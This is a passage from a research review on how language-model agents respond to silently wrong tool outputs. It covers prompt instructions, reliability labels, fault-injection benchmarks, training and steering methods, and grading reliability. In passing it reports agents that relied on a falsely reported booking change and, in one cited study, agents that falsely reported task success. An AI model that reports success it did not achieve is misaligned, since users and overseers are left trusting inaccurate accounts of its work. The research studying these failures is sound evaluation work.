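In search, Compare cost 3.3 points of accuracy when the results were correct and prevented 7.8 points of adoption when they were wrong. Let q be the share of searches that return wrong results. If losing a right answer is exactly as bad as passing on a wrong value, the cost and the benefit balance when

(1 − q) × 3.3 = q × 7.8

q = 3.3 / (3.3 + 7.8) ≈ 0.30

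The instruction does more harm than good when the fault rate is below about 30 percent, and few people would keep using a search tool that gave wrong results that often.

The break-even rate depends on how gains and losses are counted. The 7.8-point drop in adoption comes from comparing somewhat different sets of questions, because the models did not always receive a wrong result on the same ones. On questions where they received one under both prompts, adoption fell by 5.3 points, which puts the break-even rate at 38 percent. Avoiding the planted value doesn't guarantee a right answer, so a developer who cares only about right answers should set the rate higher still. But if a wrong value does ten times as much harm as a lost right answer, the 7.8 points count as 78 and the break-even rate drops to 4 percent.

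The average also hides large differences between the models.

| Model | Accuracy: plain | Accuracy: Compare | Adoption: plain | Adoption: Compare | Runs with a wrong result: plain | Runs with a wrong result: Compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 90.7% | 71.5% | 81.9% | 77.9% | 90% | 49% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 93.3% | 92.6% | 66.0% | 63.5% | 82% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 95.8% | 96.2% | 72.0% | 56.1% | 71% | 96% |
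| GPT-5.4 nano | 93.5% | 93.3% | 83.4% | 79.6% | 78% | 92% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94.7% | 94.0% | 81.4% | 68.4% | 94% | 98% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 97.4% | 98.1% | 67.7% | 60.1% | 99% | 100% |

Nearly all the lost accuracy comes from Qwen3 30B. With Compare, it received a wrong result in only about half of its runs, so it had probably stopped searching on many questions and answered from memory, which is right only 42 percent of the time. It seems to have lost more correct answers by skipping searches than by rejecting what it found. Skipping searches also meant it received fewer wrong results. Across all 418 questions, the share on which it received and adopted the planted value fell from 74 to 38 percent, a benefit not reflected in the adoption rate.

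The other five models lost an average of 0.1 points, indistinguishable from zero. For them, the instruction would be worth using even if the search tool were rarely wrong. But their gains are less certain than the adoption rates suggest. GPT-5.4 mini's adoption rate fell by 16 points, mostly because it received wrong results on 85 additional questions and adopted the wrong result on only 13 of them. On the questions where it received a wrong result under both prompts, its rate fell by 3.1 points.

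The break-even rate also depends on what the model knows about the subject. For facts that never change, Compare lowered accuracy by 1.7 points and adoption by 12.6, so the break-even rate is 12 percent. For fast-changing facts, it lowered accuracy by 3.6 points and adoption by only 4.3, so the rate is 46 percent. The model's memory of fast-changing facts can be out of date, which makes it a poor check on a search result.

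### Follow-up checks and reliability labels

Yang and colleagues recommend Verify as the best compromise, and the averages support this. Verify reduced adoption with all three tools without a measurable loss of accuracy. It occasionally adds an extra call, which the model makes only if it has detected a conflict.

The experiment probably understates how well such checks can work, because its faults were permanent. If only one web page were wrong, a different query could find a correct one.

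The averages again hide large differences between models. In the code task, on matched problems, Verify cut GPT-5.4 nano's adoption by 29.1 points and GPT-5.4 mini's by 7.4, while Compare cut nano's by 7.1 points and mini's by 25.1. Verify's gains with the sub-agent came from GPT-OSS-20B and Muse Glimmer; Qwen3 30B adopted more false claims than before. A developer would have to test both instructions on the model they plan to use.

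The provider of a search tool could also label its results. Yang and colleagues attached a label to each corrupted search result and told the models to consider the label.

| Label on the wrong results | Adoption |
|---|---|
| None, plain prompt | 75.4% |
| Reliability: low | 70.3% |
| Reliability: high | 74.9% |
| Reliability: 0.10 | 71.5% |
| Reliability: 0.95 | 73.7% |
| Source: X | 71.1% |
| Source: Wikipedia | 72.4% |

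The label "low" had the clearest effect, reducing adoption of wrong values by 4.0 points on matched questions, but models still adopted 70 percent of the wrong values from results marked as unreliable. The search offered them no better source. The difference between the labels 0.10 and 0.95 was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Without the instruction to consider the labels, none of them had a significant effect on average.

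Part of the reduction may come from that instruction rather than the labels. The share of wrong values that GPT-OSS-20B adopted fell from 81.4 percent with the plain prompt to 74.6 percent even when the label rated them as highly reliable.

Yang and colleagues did not put labels on correct results, so the harm from labeling a correct result "low" is unknown. A real provider would have to apply labels without knowing which results are wrong, since a provider that knew could remove the wrong results.

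### An instruction that changed nothing

Kraishan tested a simpler remedy in multi-step tasks by adding one line to the prompt, asking the agent to check briefly after each tool call whether the result matched its expectations. Kraishan ran 480 trials with this line, using the reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Claude Haiku 4.5.

With the line, detection rose by 0.6 points in the non-reasoning version and 2.5 points in the reasoning version, but neither change was statistically significant. Detection of silent faults fell from 60.6 to 59.6 percent. False alarms, in which agents rejected correct results, did not change.

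In the broken-calculator experiment of 2024, a two-sentence disclaimer had helped considerably. Kraishan's explanation is that those models judged a single output on request, while his agents had to notice a problem while carrying out a plan. This is plausible but incomplete, because the disclaimer also helped when the 2024 models only had to answer an equation, not judge the calculator. ToolMaze's warning also raised completion in multi-step tasks, although Zhu and colleagues conclude that superficial prompting does not solve the problem.

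The wording may explain more, since the disclaimer and the ToolMaze prompt both told the model that tools can be wrong, whereas Kraishan's line only asked for a check. If an agent has no particular expectation of a tool's output, almost any plausible value will pass that check. No one has tested the three wordings on the same tasks, and Kraishan cautions that his result covers one prompt and two models.

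### What an agent's complaint is worth

Suppose a developer decides to act whenever an agent treats a tool return as a problem. Kraishan's agents did so for 58.8 percent of silent faults and for 26.8 percent of successful calls with no fault. If h and f are these two rates and π is the share of calls that are faulty, the share of complaints that concern a fault is

P(fault | complaint) = hπ / [hπ + f(1 − π)]

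Suppose 1 percent of 10,000 calls return faulty results. The agent would complain about 59 of the 100 faulty results and about 2,653 of the 9,900 correct ones. Only 59 of the 2,712 complaints, or 2.2 percent, would be about faulty results, so someone investigating them all would read about 46 complaints for each fault found.

| Share of calls that are faulty | Share of complaints that concern a fault |
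|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 30% | 48% |

Catching every fault would barely help if the false-alarm rate stayed the same. At a fault rate of 1 percent, the share of complaints that are right would rise only from 2.2 to 3.6 percent. For half of them to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 26.8 to 0.6 percent. Simple rules come closer to this than the agents do. On the harder ToolMaze tasks, Panthi and Abdelfattah's rules caught 79.6 percent of silent faults and flagged 1.39 percent of correct returns. With that performance, about 37 percent of flags would be right at the same 1 percent fault rate.

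The calculation is somewhat unfair to the agents, because real tools also produce problems that no experimenter planted. The 26.8 percent excludes runs without planted faults in which Kraishan's simulations returned genuine errors. Agents rightly acknowledged 90 percent of those errors, and a developer would see these complaints too. These justified complaints made up close to half of all complaints in runs without planted faults. Some of the others may also have been reasonable, for instance if a successful call returned unwelcome news that the agent passed on to the user. A complaint also doesn't mean that the agent discarded the value.

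How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after each one. If a complaint triggers a second query, the agent makes about a quarter more calls. If a complaint stops a payment or wakes an engineer, people will soon start ignoring the agent's complaints.

Most experiments are too small to show whether an agent's false-alarm rate is low enough. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi are among the few who measure it, as the share of correct tool outputs that an agent flags as wrong when checking them. They ran 31 fault-free trials for each version of their mathematics agents. Even an agent with no false alarms in 31 trials could have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9 percent. At that rate, if 1 percent of tool outputs were wrong, roughly nine in ten of the agent's flags would be false alarms.

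## Training and steering models to resist wrong tool results

Besides prompting an agent to be careful each time it runs, as in the last section, developers can change the model itself by training it on faulty tool results or by altering its internal activity as it works. Several projects report large gains from training on tool failures, but most of those failures came with an error message. When Yang and colleagues trained models on silently wrong search results, the gains were small and often brought drawbacks.

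### Three ways to train on faults

Suppose a calculator returns 21 for (2 + 3) × 5 in a training trajectory, and the model has to continue from there.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the model an example of a good continuation, such as one that works out 25 and mentions the calculator's error. Because training raises the probability of every token in the example, the model learns to imitate its wording and length as well as its response to the error.

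Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses two continuations from the same point: y⁺, which answers 25, and y⁻, which answers 21. Training minimises

loss = −log σ(β[log(π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻))])

where π is a continuation's probability under the model in training, π₀ is its probability under the original model, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the model comes to favour 25 over 21 more strongly than it originally did.

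Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the model write several answers of its own, and a program gives each a reward R. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of four answers is 25 and earns 1, while the other three are 21 and earn 0, the advantages are about 1.73 and −0.58. If all four are 21, which is likely when a model almost always accepts the wrong value, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing about which answer is better.

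### Training on faults that report themselves

*PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) trained an agent with supervised fine-tuning on more than 50,000 trajectories, about 80 percent of which contained a failure. A program cut each failed trajectory at its first execution error, and GPT-5 wrote a recovery from that point, such as a retry or a switch to another tool. When the trained agent encounters an error, the system finds the most similar of more than 55 stored examples and supplies the matching recovery.

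Gemma-3-12B's recovery rate rose from 23.75 to 89.68 percent (the abstract also gives 89.86). Without the lookup, which gave the agent advice after an error, the trained model reached only 61.4 percent, so much of the gain came from that advice. GPT-5 also simulated the tools and graded the recoveries, so the trained model may have scored well partly because it learned the kind of recovery that GPT-5 rates highly.

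Vuddanti and colleagues give 11 examples of faults, including timeouts, refused logins, overloaded servers and malformed data, and all 11 produce explicit errors. The paper mentions silent failures several times, once as a form that an injected fault can take, but it doesn't report how many of its injected faults were silent. It describes its benchmark as a test of recovery after explicit failures. It also claims to have cut silent failures nearly threefold, but there the term refers to cases in which the agent falsely reported success. The rise to nearly 90 percent is therefore no evidence that the model would reject a plausible but wrong 21. The method is also poorly suited to such a fault, because both the cutting program and the lookup need an explicit error to react to.

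*Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to recover from its own bad calls to working tools. When a call is wrong, a second model, which can see the correct call, writes an error message, for example that the parameter "status" expects the value OPEN. The model in training then makes several new attempts from that point, and GRPO rewards the better ones.

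Compared with ordinary GRPO, this method raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on multi-step tasks from 42.75 to 46.75 percent and its error recovery rate by 5.7 points. When every error in training produced the same generic message, accuracy reached only 44 percent. Most of the accuracy gain therefore depended on specific error messages, which silent faults don't produce.

In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used a method they call ToolRL-DR, which trains a 3-billion-parameter model using GRPO and 16 kinds of disturbance, such as typing errors in the user's request, decoy tools with the same name as the right one, and misleading tool descriptions. They deliberately left faulty tool returns out of the training, then tested whether the model could handle them anyway.

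In this test, the model's first call always failed with one of six explicitly reported faults, such as a timeout or a server error, and the model earned full credit if it then called the right tool. Training closed about 27 percent of the gap between performance with and without these faults. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the trained model retried more persistently. Retrying helps after a timeout, but an agent that receives a plausible wrong number has no obvious reason to retry.

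Recovery training could still help with silent faults if something else exposed them. Panthi and Abdelfattah's program adds notes to suspicious tool results, but their agents often failed even after reading a note. A model trained to recover might do better, though no one appears to have tested one with such notes.

### A training mix with some silent faults

*Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) includes wrong values among its tool faults. Unless a tool is blocked for the whole task, each call has a 40 percent chance of a fault, up to five per task. Six of the nine fault types are announced. The three silent ones empty important fields, return out-of-date values, or change a value by 10 to 25 percent. Silent faults make up 35 percent of the mix, and changed values only 12.5 percent.

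Researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 937 customer-service tasks with a variant of GRPO that mainly rewards completing the task. They also wrote a memory note for the prompt that listed substitute tools, recovery rules and how often tasks had succeeded after each type of error. On 402 other tasks with faults, the original model completed 20.1 percent. Training alone raised this to 26.4 percent, the note alone to 36.9 percent, and both together to 40.8 percent. Completion without faults stayed close to 64 percent throughout.

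The gains were much smaller for silent faults:

| Type of fault | Original model | With the note | With the note and training | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced (average of six types) | 12.3% | 31.2% | 37.9% | 25.6 points |
| Missing data | 20.6% | 29.1% | 33.6% | 13.0 points |
| Out-of-date value | 28.9% | 31.6% | 37.0% | 8.1 points |
| Value changed by 10–25% | 33.8% | 29.2% | 39.8% | 6.0 points |

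When tool responses contained changed values, the note alone lowered completion by 4.6 points. It instructed the agent to confirm every required field from actual tool responses, which may have made the agent trust a wrong response more. Training then added 10.5 points, which is the most encouraging sign in these studies that a model can learn to handle silent faults.

But the figure doesn't isolate wrong values, because a task with a changed value could also contain timeouts and other errors. A model that had only become better at retrying could complete more of these tasks. As in Kraishan's experiment, the faults changed only what the agent read, so an agent could sometimes succeed without noticing them. Chen and colleagues did not measure how often agents adopted the wrong values and trained each model only once.

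Their survey of earlier benchmarks describes *PALADIN* as covering factual errors. But the survey omits the rate limits and refused logins that *PALADIN* lists, so it is weak evidence that *PALADIN* tested wrong values.

### Training on wrong search results

Yang and colleagues tested whether training makes models less likely to accept wrong tool results. They trained Qwen3-30B, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 4 31B on factual questions with made-up search results. They then used their 418 FreshQA questions to measure how often the models answered correctly when given correct results and how often they adopted plausible wrong ones.

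The plain SFT version used 194 successful trajectories with correct results. A second version added 64 trajectories in which Qwen had resisted a wrong result. DPO used 327 pairs, each with one answer that resisted a wrong result and one that adopted it. GRPO used 452 questions, each tried with correct results and with corrupted ones, and rewarded only correct answers.

The table shows changes in percentage points from each untrained model. An asterisk marks a change whose 95 percent confidence interval excludes zero.

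| Method | Qwen: accuracy | Qwen: adoption | GPT-OSS: accuracy | GPT-OSS: adoption | Gemma: accuracy | Gemma: adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | −1.2 | −1.2 | −11.0* | +12.1* | −7.2* | −6.1* |
| SFT with recoveries | −2.2 | −4.5* | −8.9* | +9.7* | −3.6* | +4.4 |
| DPO | −1.7 | −4.7* | −0.7 | −1.4 | −0.2 | −1.1 |
| GRPO | −0.7 | −2.5 | +0.2 | +2.4 | 0.0 | +0.8 |

DPO was the only method that lowered adoption in all three models. Even its largest reduction, in Qwen, only lowered adoption from 83.1 to 78.4 percent of wrong answers. Qwen's accuracy also fell by 1.7 points, but this drop and both increases in adoption under GRPO could be due to chance.

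Imitation lowered all three models' accuracy when tool results were correct, and the drop was clear in GPT-OSS and Gemma. These two may have lost more because Qwen wrote the examples, so they had to imitate another model's style. GPT-OSS also accepted more wrong results, so excessive distrust can't explain its decline.

The mix of training questions may explain why GRPO did so little. Half of its 904 prompts had correct search results. The other half had four groups of 113: plausible wrong answers, mismatched answers, nonexistent answers, and mixed results with one wrong and four right. A model that rejected the mismatched and nonexistent answers but otherwise accepted the search results, following the majority when they conflicted, would be right on 565 of the remaining 678 prompts, or 83 percent. Without a tool, these models were right on only 38 to 55 percent of the FreshQA questions.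 If they were no more accurate without a tool on the training questions, and could not tell plausible wrong results from correct ones, accepting the search results would earn more reward than resisting them.

These training runs were small, and larger ones might work better, but more corrupted data alone did not help in a further test. Yang and colleagues trained Gemma 4 12B to match a teacher model's word probabilities, with wrong results in 10, 25 or 80 percent of the training examples. Accuracy with correct results fell from 93.1 percent to between 58.6 and 73.0 percent, and adoption of wrong answers rose slightly, from 79.1 percent to between 80.6 and 82.2 percent. The trained versions received the wrong answer on only 91 to 180 questions, compared with 359 before training, probably because they searched less. They therefore passed on fewer wrong answers in total, but only by losing much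 of the tool's benefit.

### Probes for wrong returns

As a language model reads text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can test what information the activations contain with a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses them to estimate, for example, whether a tool return was wrong:

P(wrong return) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, and the researchers fit the weights w and the constant b on labelled examples.

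Yang and colleagues recorded activations just after the code executor's first return, before the model wrote more. They used only runs in which the model accepted the returned value, whether it was right or wrong. On problems not used to fit them, the probes distinguished correct from wrong returns with an AUC of 0.997 for Qwen3-30B, 0.993 for GPT-OSS-20B and 1.000 for Gemma 4 31B, where 1 means perfect separation. The activations therefore differed between correct and wrong returns, even though the model accepted both.

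A probe can separate wrong returns from correct ones without showing what distinguishes them, so its success doesn't establish that the models knew which returns were wrong. The model may have computed the right answer, or the probe may have picked up a superficial cue. For instance, if the agent's code rounds its output to three decimal places and the experiment then multiplies that output by 1.2047, the result can have more decimal places than a correct one.

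About 15 percent of the smaller errors in this task were between 1 and 2 percent, too small for a rough estimate to catch. The probe still separated nearly all the correct returns from the wrong ones, so it probably relied on either a precise answer inside the model or a cue in how the wrong numbers looked.

A control could help decide between these. Researchers could have the code print random numbers from a file the model can't see, and multiply some of them by the same factors. The model could not know the right values, so a probe that still detected the altered ones would be relying on superficial cues. Researchers could also fit a probe on multiplied numbers and test it on numbers with swapped digits.

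Even a probe that passed these tests would not show that the model uses the information. A model might compute something close to 25 in one layer, while the later layers that produce its answer copy 21 from the calculator.

### Steering

To find out whether such a difference affects behaviour, researchers can change the activations and see what the model does. Yang and colleagues averaged the difference between activations after wrong and after correct returns on 200 arithmetic problems. They then added this difference to the model's activations on 100 other problems, from the first tool return onwards:

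h′ = h + αgv

where v is the direction of the average difference, g is the average gap along that direction, and α is the strength. With α = 1, the activations after a correct return move, on average, to where they would be after a wrong one. A negative α pushes them the opposite way.

| Model | Strength α | Adoption of wrong returns | Accuracy with wrong returns | Accuracy with correct returns |
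|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | −0.5 | 83% | 2% | not tested |
| Qwen3-30B | 0 | 58% | 23% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B | +0.25 | 45% | 29% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B | +1 | 3% | 2% | 10% |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.5 | 29% | 36% | not tested |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 28% | 17% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.25 | 25% | 7% | 99% |
| Gemma 4 31B | +1 | 23% | 10% | 24% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −0.5 | 51% | 31% | not tested |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0 | 46% | 28% | 100% |
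| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.25 | 42% | 29% | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +1 | 31% | 27% | 87% |

Mild steering worked best in Qwen. Adoption of wrong values fell by 13 points, and the model solved six more problems out of 100 when the executor returned wrong values, with no loss of accuracy when the returns were correct. Full-strength steering cut adoption to 3 percent, but the model then got 90 percent of the problems wrong when the executor was right and often failed to give a usable answer when the executor was wrong. Measuring adoption without accuracy would have made full-strength steering look like a success.

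Steering Gemma towards "wrong return" lowered its accuracy with wrong returns, while steering it the opposite way more than doubled that accuracy. These results don't fit the idea that the direction represents doubt. The direction may combine several differences between the two kinds of run, only some of which concern whether the value is correct.

The test also limited the models to 300 tokens per turn, which may be too few to check a doubtful result by working out a long product or a logarithm. Steering and probing also used different layers, so the weak results don't show that the information found by the probes is useless.

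### Why training may fail

A model can learn to reject a wrong value without knowing the right one. In the search test, a model that didn't remember the right answer could only guess or admit uncertainty, and GRPO didn't reward admitting uncertainty. The reward in *Bench2Robust* likewise gave no credit for correctly stopping when a task had become impossible. Training that rewards only right answers can't teach a model to warn its user when it doesn't know the answer.

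A model can also learn what the injected faults look like instead of learning to check values. If a training set contains wrong results rewritten by a language model, like those in Yang and colleagues' evaluation, and unedited correct results, an agent trained on it may learn to reject rewritten text. It would score well on new faults from the same source but accept an ordinary mistake on a real web page.

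General distrust of tools would produce the same fall in adoption of wrong results. The best test for this distrust uses correct results that contradict the model's memory, since even a very distrustful model would accept results that match its memory.

| Possible cause | Test on new problems | Result that would point to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no better answer | Compare questions it could and could not answer before training, then add a second, working tool | It improves only where it has a memory or a second source to rely on |
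| The model has learned the style of the faults | Use real tool errors, and correct results rewritten by the program that made the faults | It accepts the real errors and rejects the rewritten correct results |
| The model distrusts tools in general | Give it correct results that contradict its memory | It rejects them more often than it did before training |

Researchers could start by running the original 3-billion-parameter model and the trained versions that Zhou and colleagues have released on the corrupted search and code tasks. This would show whether training on misleading requests and tool descriptions, which improved how the model handled error messages, also makes a model less likely to accept a wrong value.

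## Why acceptance rates differ between the experiments

In tests of wrong search results, Yang and colleagues found that agents adopted a plausible wrong answer 68.0 percent of the time, while *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* reports that agents still reached the right answer in 87.5 percent of runs. Both findings can be true because the researchers created the wrong results differently and measured different outcomes. The table compares these choices across the main experiments.

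| Experiment | Tool | Wrong value | One-off or persistent | Correct evidence still available | Warning to the agent | Measure and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | calculator, output pasted into the prompt | changed digits, length or sign | no second call possible | the model's own arithmetic | in some prompts | correct answers without a warning: 16–84% |
| Yang and colleagues, search | web search | plausible rival answer | persistent | only the model's memory | none | wrong value in the final answer: 68.0% |
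| Yang and colleagues, code | code executor | number off by a factor of up to 2, half with the wrong sign | persistent | own arithmetic or a test calculation | none | wrong value in the final answer: 35.5% |
| *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* | Wikipedia search | six kinds | one-off | later searches | none reported | correct final answer: 87.5% |
| Kraishan | simulated files, trades and bookings | number moved by 20–60%, item dropped or field replaced | one-off | later calls | a hint that tools may behave unexpectedly | agent treats the return as a problem: 58.8% |
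| Zhu and colleagues | simulated tools | deliberately implausible value | both | a repeated call or another tool, in some tasks | in one of two prompts | recovery with the warning: 27.7% one-off, 17.6% persistent |
| Gurram | simulated weather, calendar and medical tools | correct return for the wrong input | one-off | a repeated call | none | wrong final answer: 74.5%, against 52.4% without the fault |
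| He and colleagues | airline booking tool | false report of success | tied to one request | the stored booking | a cue to reread the booking | reliance on the report: 72% |
| *ToolGate* | image-analysis tools | natural errors | not controlled | the image | none | correct answer turns wrong: 13.9% |

Much of the gap between the two search tests is probably due to whether the error persisted when an agent searched again. When Yang and colleagues' agents repeated their search for the German chancellor, they got the same wrong answer, Olaf Scholz. In the other test, a second search could return the right name. An agent that always searched twice and believed the latest result would adopt the wrong answer every time in the first test and recover every time in the second, although it would be equally credulous in both.

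The choice of questions matters too. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* used only questions the agents had already answered correctly with working tools, while many of Yang and colleagues' questions were about recent events. But the override rate was still 56.4 percent on questions the models could answer unaided, so easier questions can't explain most of the difference.

Whether a fault persists matters less if agents don't repeat the call. In ToolMaze, agents recovered from one-off silent faults only 10 percentage points more often than from persistent ones, because recovering meant repeating a call that seemed to have worked. An agent answering a HotpotQA question often has to search again even if it doesn't suspect a fault.

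The choice of measure can reverse which faults look worse. Kraishan's agents noticed announced faults far more often than silent ones. But Wang and colleagues found that failed calls lowered task scores more than any other tool fault. Similarly, in Kraishan's experiment, a missing tool was the only fault that clearly changed how tasks ended. A tool that returns nothing can stop a task, whereas an agent given a slightly wrong number may finish the task and misinform the user.

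### Building a plausible fault

Suppose a car with a 40-litre tank holds 30 litres of fuel, and a researcher raises the reported level by a random 20 to 60 percent. At 20 percent, the tool returns 36 litres, and an agent with no other information about the fuel can't know that this is wrong. At 60 percent, it returns 48 litres, which is more than the tank can hold. Because the same rule produces such different errors, an average acceptance rate would not show how agents respond to either kind.

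A researcher can make the smaller error checkable by adding evidence to the task. If the agent has read a level of 20 litres and then added 10, it can work out that the level should be 30. A reading of 36 is still plausible, but the agent can now detect that it is wrong.

The wrong value should also keep the type and format of the original, because a word where the agent expects a number would reveal the fault. Before collecting data, Kraishan ran an automatic test to confirm that each corrupted value kept its type, that the fault occurred exactly once, and that the simulated world stayed unchanged. The exception was an empty result, which the program replaced with placeholder text in 2 of the 374 corruption trials he analysed.

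If a fault is meant to be persistent, an agent that repeats a query must get the same wrong answer, since a new random one would expose the fault. Yang and colleagues used one wrong answer for each question and stored the edited search results, so identical queries returned identical text to every model. They also removed the right answer from web addresses. In the code task, they drew a new error whenever rounding would have hidden the old one.

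Applying the same error to every number can itself give the agent a clue that something is wrong. The program changed every printed number by the same factor, so a 20 percent error would turn the line "12 + 13 = 25" into "14.4 + 15.6 = 30". The new sum is correct, but the agent can see that it was adding different numbers.

Finally, the researcher has to confirm that the agent received the wrong value, as Yang and colleagues did for each search run. Panthi and Abdelfattah discarded an entire run of their experiment with incident-based faults after an audit found that the program had placed the faults imprecisely.

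Researchers can base the errors on mistakes that other fields have already classified. Zhang and colleagues, who built RITE, drew on catalogues of database errors and of factual errors in summaries. Errors based on these catalogues include replacing a name with a near-duplicate, changing an attribute, moving a number into a different range, and returning an outdated value.

Wang and colleagues took a more adversarial approach in *AgentNoiseBench*. They first studied logs of real conversations between users and agents, and chose faults that were both common and costly. A language model G then generated the faults, following a prompt θ that the researchers repeatedly revised to do as much damage as possible:

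θ* = argmax L(A, G(x; θ)), provided that the task remains solvable

Here x is the original user message or tool return, A is a strong reference agent, and L is the performance that A loses. The experiment used the most damaging prompt found, θ*, unchanged for all the models tested. Faults lowered performance by an average of 20.8 percent.

This method makes the comparison between models fairer, but it estimates how agents cope with unusually damaging faults. The faults are of kinds found in real logs, worded in whatever way a search found to mislead an agent. Unlike Yang and colleagues' search task, this test also requires that tasks remain solvable.

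### Evidence that arrives in time

He et al. built *SSCBench* to examine when a fault-injection test supports the conclusion that an agent ignored evidence against a wrong value. They argue that the evidence must have reached the agent before it first used the value, so finding the wrong value in the agent's answer is not enough.

They set five conditions for such evidence. In the fuel example, the evidence must come from a source at least as authoritative as the wrong reading, concern the same car, and refer to the same point in time. The fault must not have altered the evidence, and the evidence must be enough to contradict the reading, given what the agent has been told about the task and its tools.

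The last condition excludes anything that only the researchers know. In one of the faults they introduced, a booking shows the wrong type of payment but keeps the original payment identifier. Someone who has studied the database may notice that the identifier's naming pattern reveals the payment type. The pattern counts as evidence only if the agent has been told what the identifiers mean.

He and colleagues accepted a case only if they could record a permitted sequence of actions in which

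T_E < T_S < ∞

where T_E is the step at which the agent has all the necessary evidence and T_S is the step at which it first uses the affected fact. They found 120 such cases and ran five agents on them, for a total of 1,191 runs with faults. Showing that the agent could have seen the evidence in time doesn't mean that it did, so they also checked the order of events in each run.

The results for the airline tool that falsely reported a successful change show why this matters:

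| When the agent saw the unchanged booking | Runs | Relied on the false report |
|---|---|---|
| Before using the report | 57 | 17 (30%) |
| After using the report | 27 | 27 (100%) |
| Never | 57 | 57 (100%) |

The overall rate of 72 percent combines agents that looked in time with agents that didn't, whose rates differ. DeepSeek V4 Pro never looked, so its results can't show how it responds to contrary evidence. Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek Flash, made 54 of the 57 timely checks, so the table doesn't establish that looking in time prevented errors.

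Two experiments with the same fault and the same models could report very different acceptance rates because of small details of the interface. The standard version of this test included a cue to look up the reservation again. When He and colleagues removed it in a comparison of 115 matched runs, the number of runs in which the agent saw the evidence in time fell from 54 to 0, and the number in which it relied on the false report rose from 76 (66 percent) to all 115.

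Agents can fail to use evidence they have in view, as the test with the misdated return flight showed. In the test with the wrong payment type, the evidence was also in the same record as the false value, but agents relied on that value in 89 of 150 runs.

He et al. recommend reporting how many runs could support each claim. They also recommend separating three outcomes that researchers often call recovery: avoiding the error, withdrawing it later, and undoing its effects. In 14 of the 17 runs where an agent relied on the false report despite having seen the booking, the agent still endorsed the report at the end.

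### Coding what the agent did

A program can check whether a number appears in an answer, but someone has to judge whether an agent doubted a result. Researchers usually give this job to a language model and compare its labels with a person's. Simple agreement can be misleading if one label is much more common than the other. They therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

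κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected if the two coders assigned their labels independently, each at their usual rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Kraishan first tried three labels: the agent did not react, it acknowledged a problem, or it noticed something odd and explained it away. Kappa between his own labels and the model's was only 0.47. Of the 32 disagreements, 19 were cases that he read as an acknowledgement and the model read as explaining away. He then asked only whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Agreement rose to 85.9 percent of 92 trials and kappa to 0.69. The chance agreement implied by these figures is about 55 percent:

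(0.859 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545) ≈ 0.69

The labels are reliable enough to support the 32-point gap between announced and silent faults. But one in seven is still in dispute, so a difference of a few points between two models is less certain.

Judging whether an answer adopts a particular name is easier. The judgments of Yang and colleagues' model matched the majority of three people on 98.5 percent of 200 search answers, with a kappa of 0.94. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, matters here because the people found adoption in only 31 of the 200 answers. A judge that never reported adoption would have matched them 84.5 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.

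The model found 28 of those 31 adoptions and produced no false positives. If it missed the same proportion throughout the experiment, the true adoption rate for search would be about 75 percent instead of 68. Three missed cases are too few to justify that correction, but they suggest the published rate is more likely too low than too high.

Summaries were harder to judge. The three people each chose a different label for 29 of 155 summaries, and the model's agreement rate of 94.4 percent excludes those 29.

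Human annotators can also agree with one another and be wrong. In Gurram's study, three annotators agreed closely (a multi-rater kappa of 0.88), but they had only short task descriptions that did not contain the correct values. A program that recomputed what the tools should have returned disagreed with the annotators' majority on 18 of 85 answers. The recomputed values supported the program in 16 of these cases, and the other two were ambiguous.

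The study's main result depended on the choice of grader. The measured harm from a wrong argument was 22.0 points with the program as grader and 2.5 points with a panel of language models. With a simple rule that looked for matching words, errors fell by 3.2 points, as if the fault had helped.

A model that judges transcripts may also mistake the presence of a fault for the agent's acceptance of it. In a study by He and colleagues, one such judge received a description of each fault. It reached a verdict on 20 of the runs in which the agent encountered the fault without relying on it, and wrongly reported reliance in 16 of them.

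### Repeating runs without a fault

In Kraishan's experiment, runs with a corrupted value matched a fault-free run 60.4 percent of the time, and two fault-free runs matched each other 63.3 percent of the time. The measured difference is only 2.9 points. Without the repeated fault-free runs, a reader might attribute the entire 39.6 percent mismatch rate to the corruption.

An agent that usually succeeds can still have low agreement between runs. Suppose it reaches its usual end state in 80 percent of runs and a different state in each of the others. Two runs will match 64 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8). If a fault lowers the 80 percent to 76, a faulty run will match a clean one about 61 percent of the time. Detecting a drop of about three points would take far more than Kraishan's 24 tasks, since the 95 percent confidence interval for his 63.3 percent runs from 53 to 73.

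Repeating runs also affects what researchers can conclude about a single case. He and colleagues ran three of their agents several times on the same cases. In 11 of 89 groups of repeated runs, the timing of the evidence varied, for example from before the agent used the false value to afterwards. Yang and colleagues repeated their main tests three times, and Wang and colleagues ran each task four times.

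### Injected and natural errors

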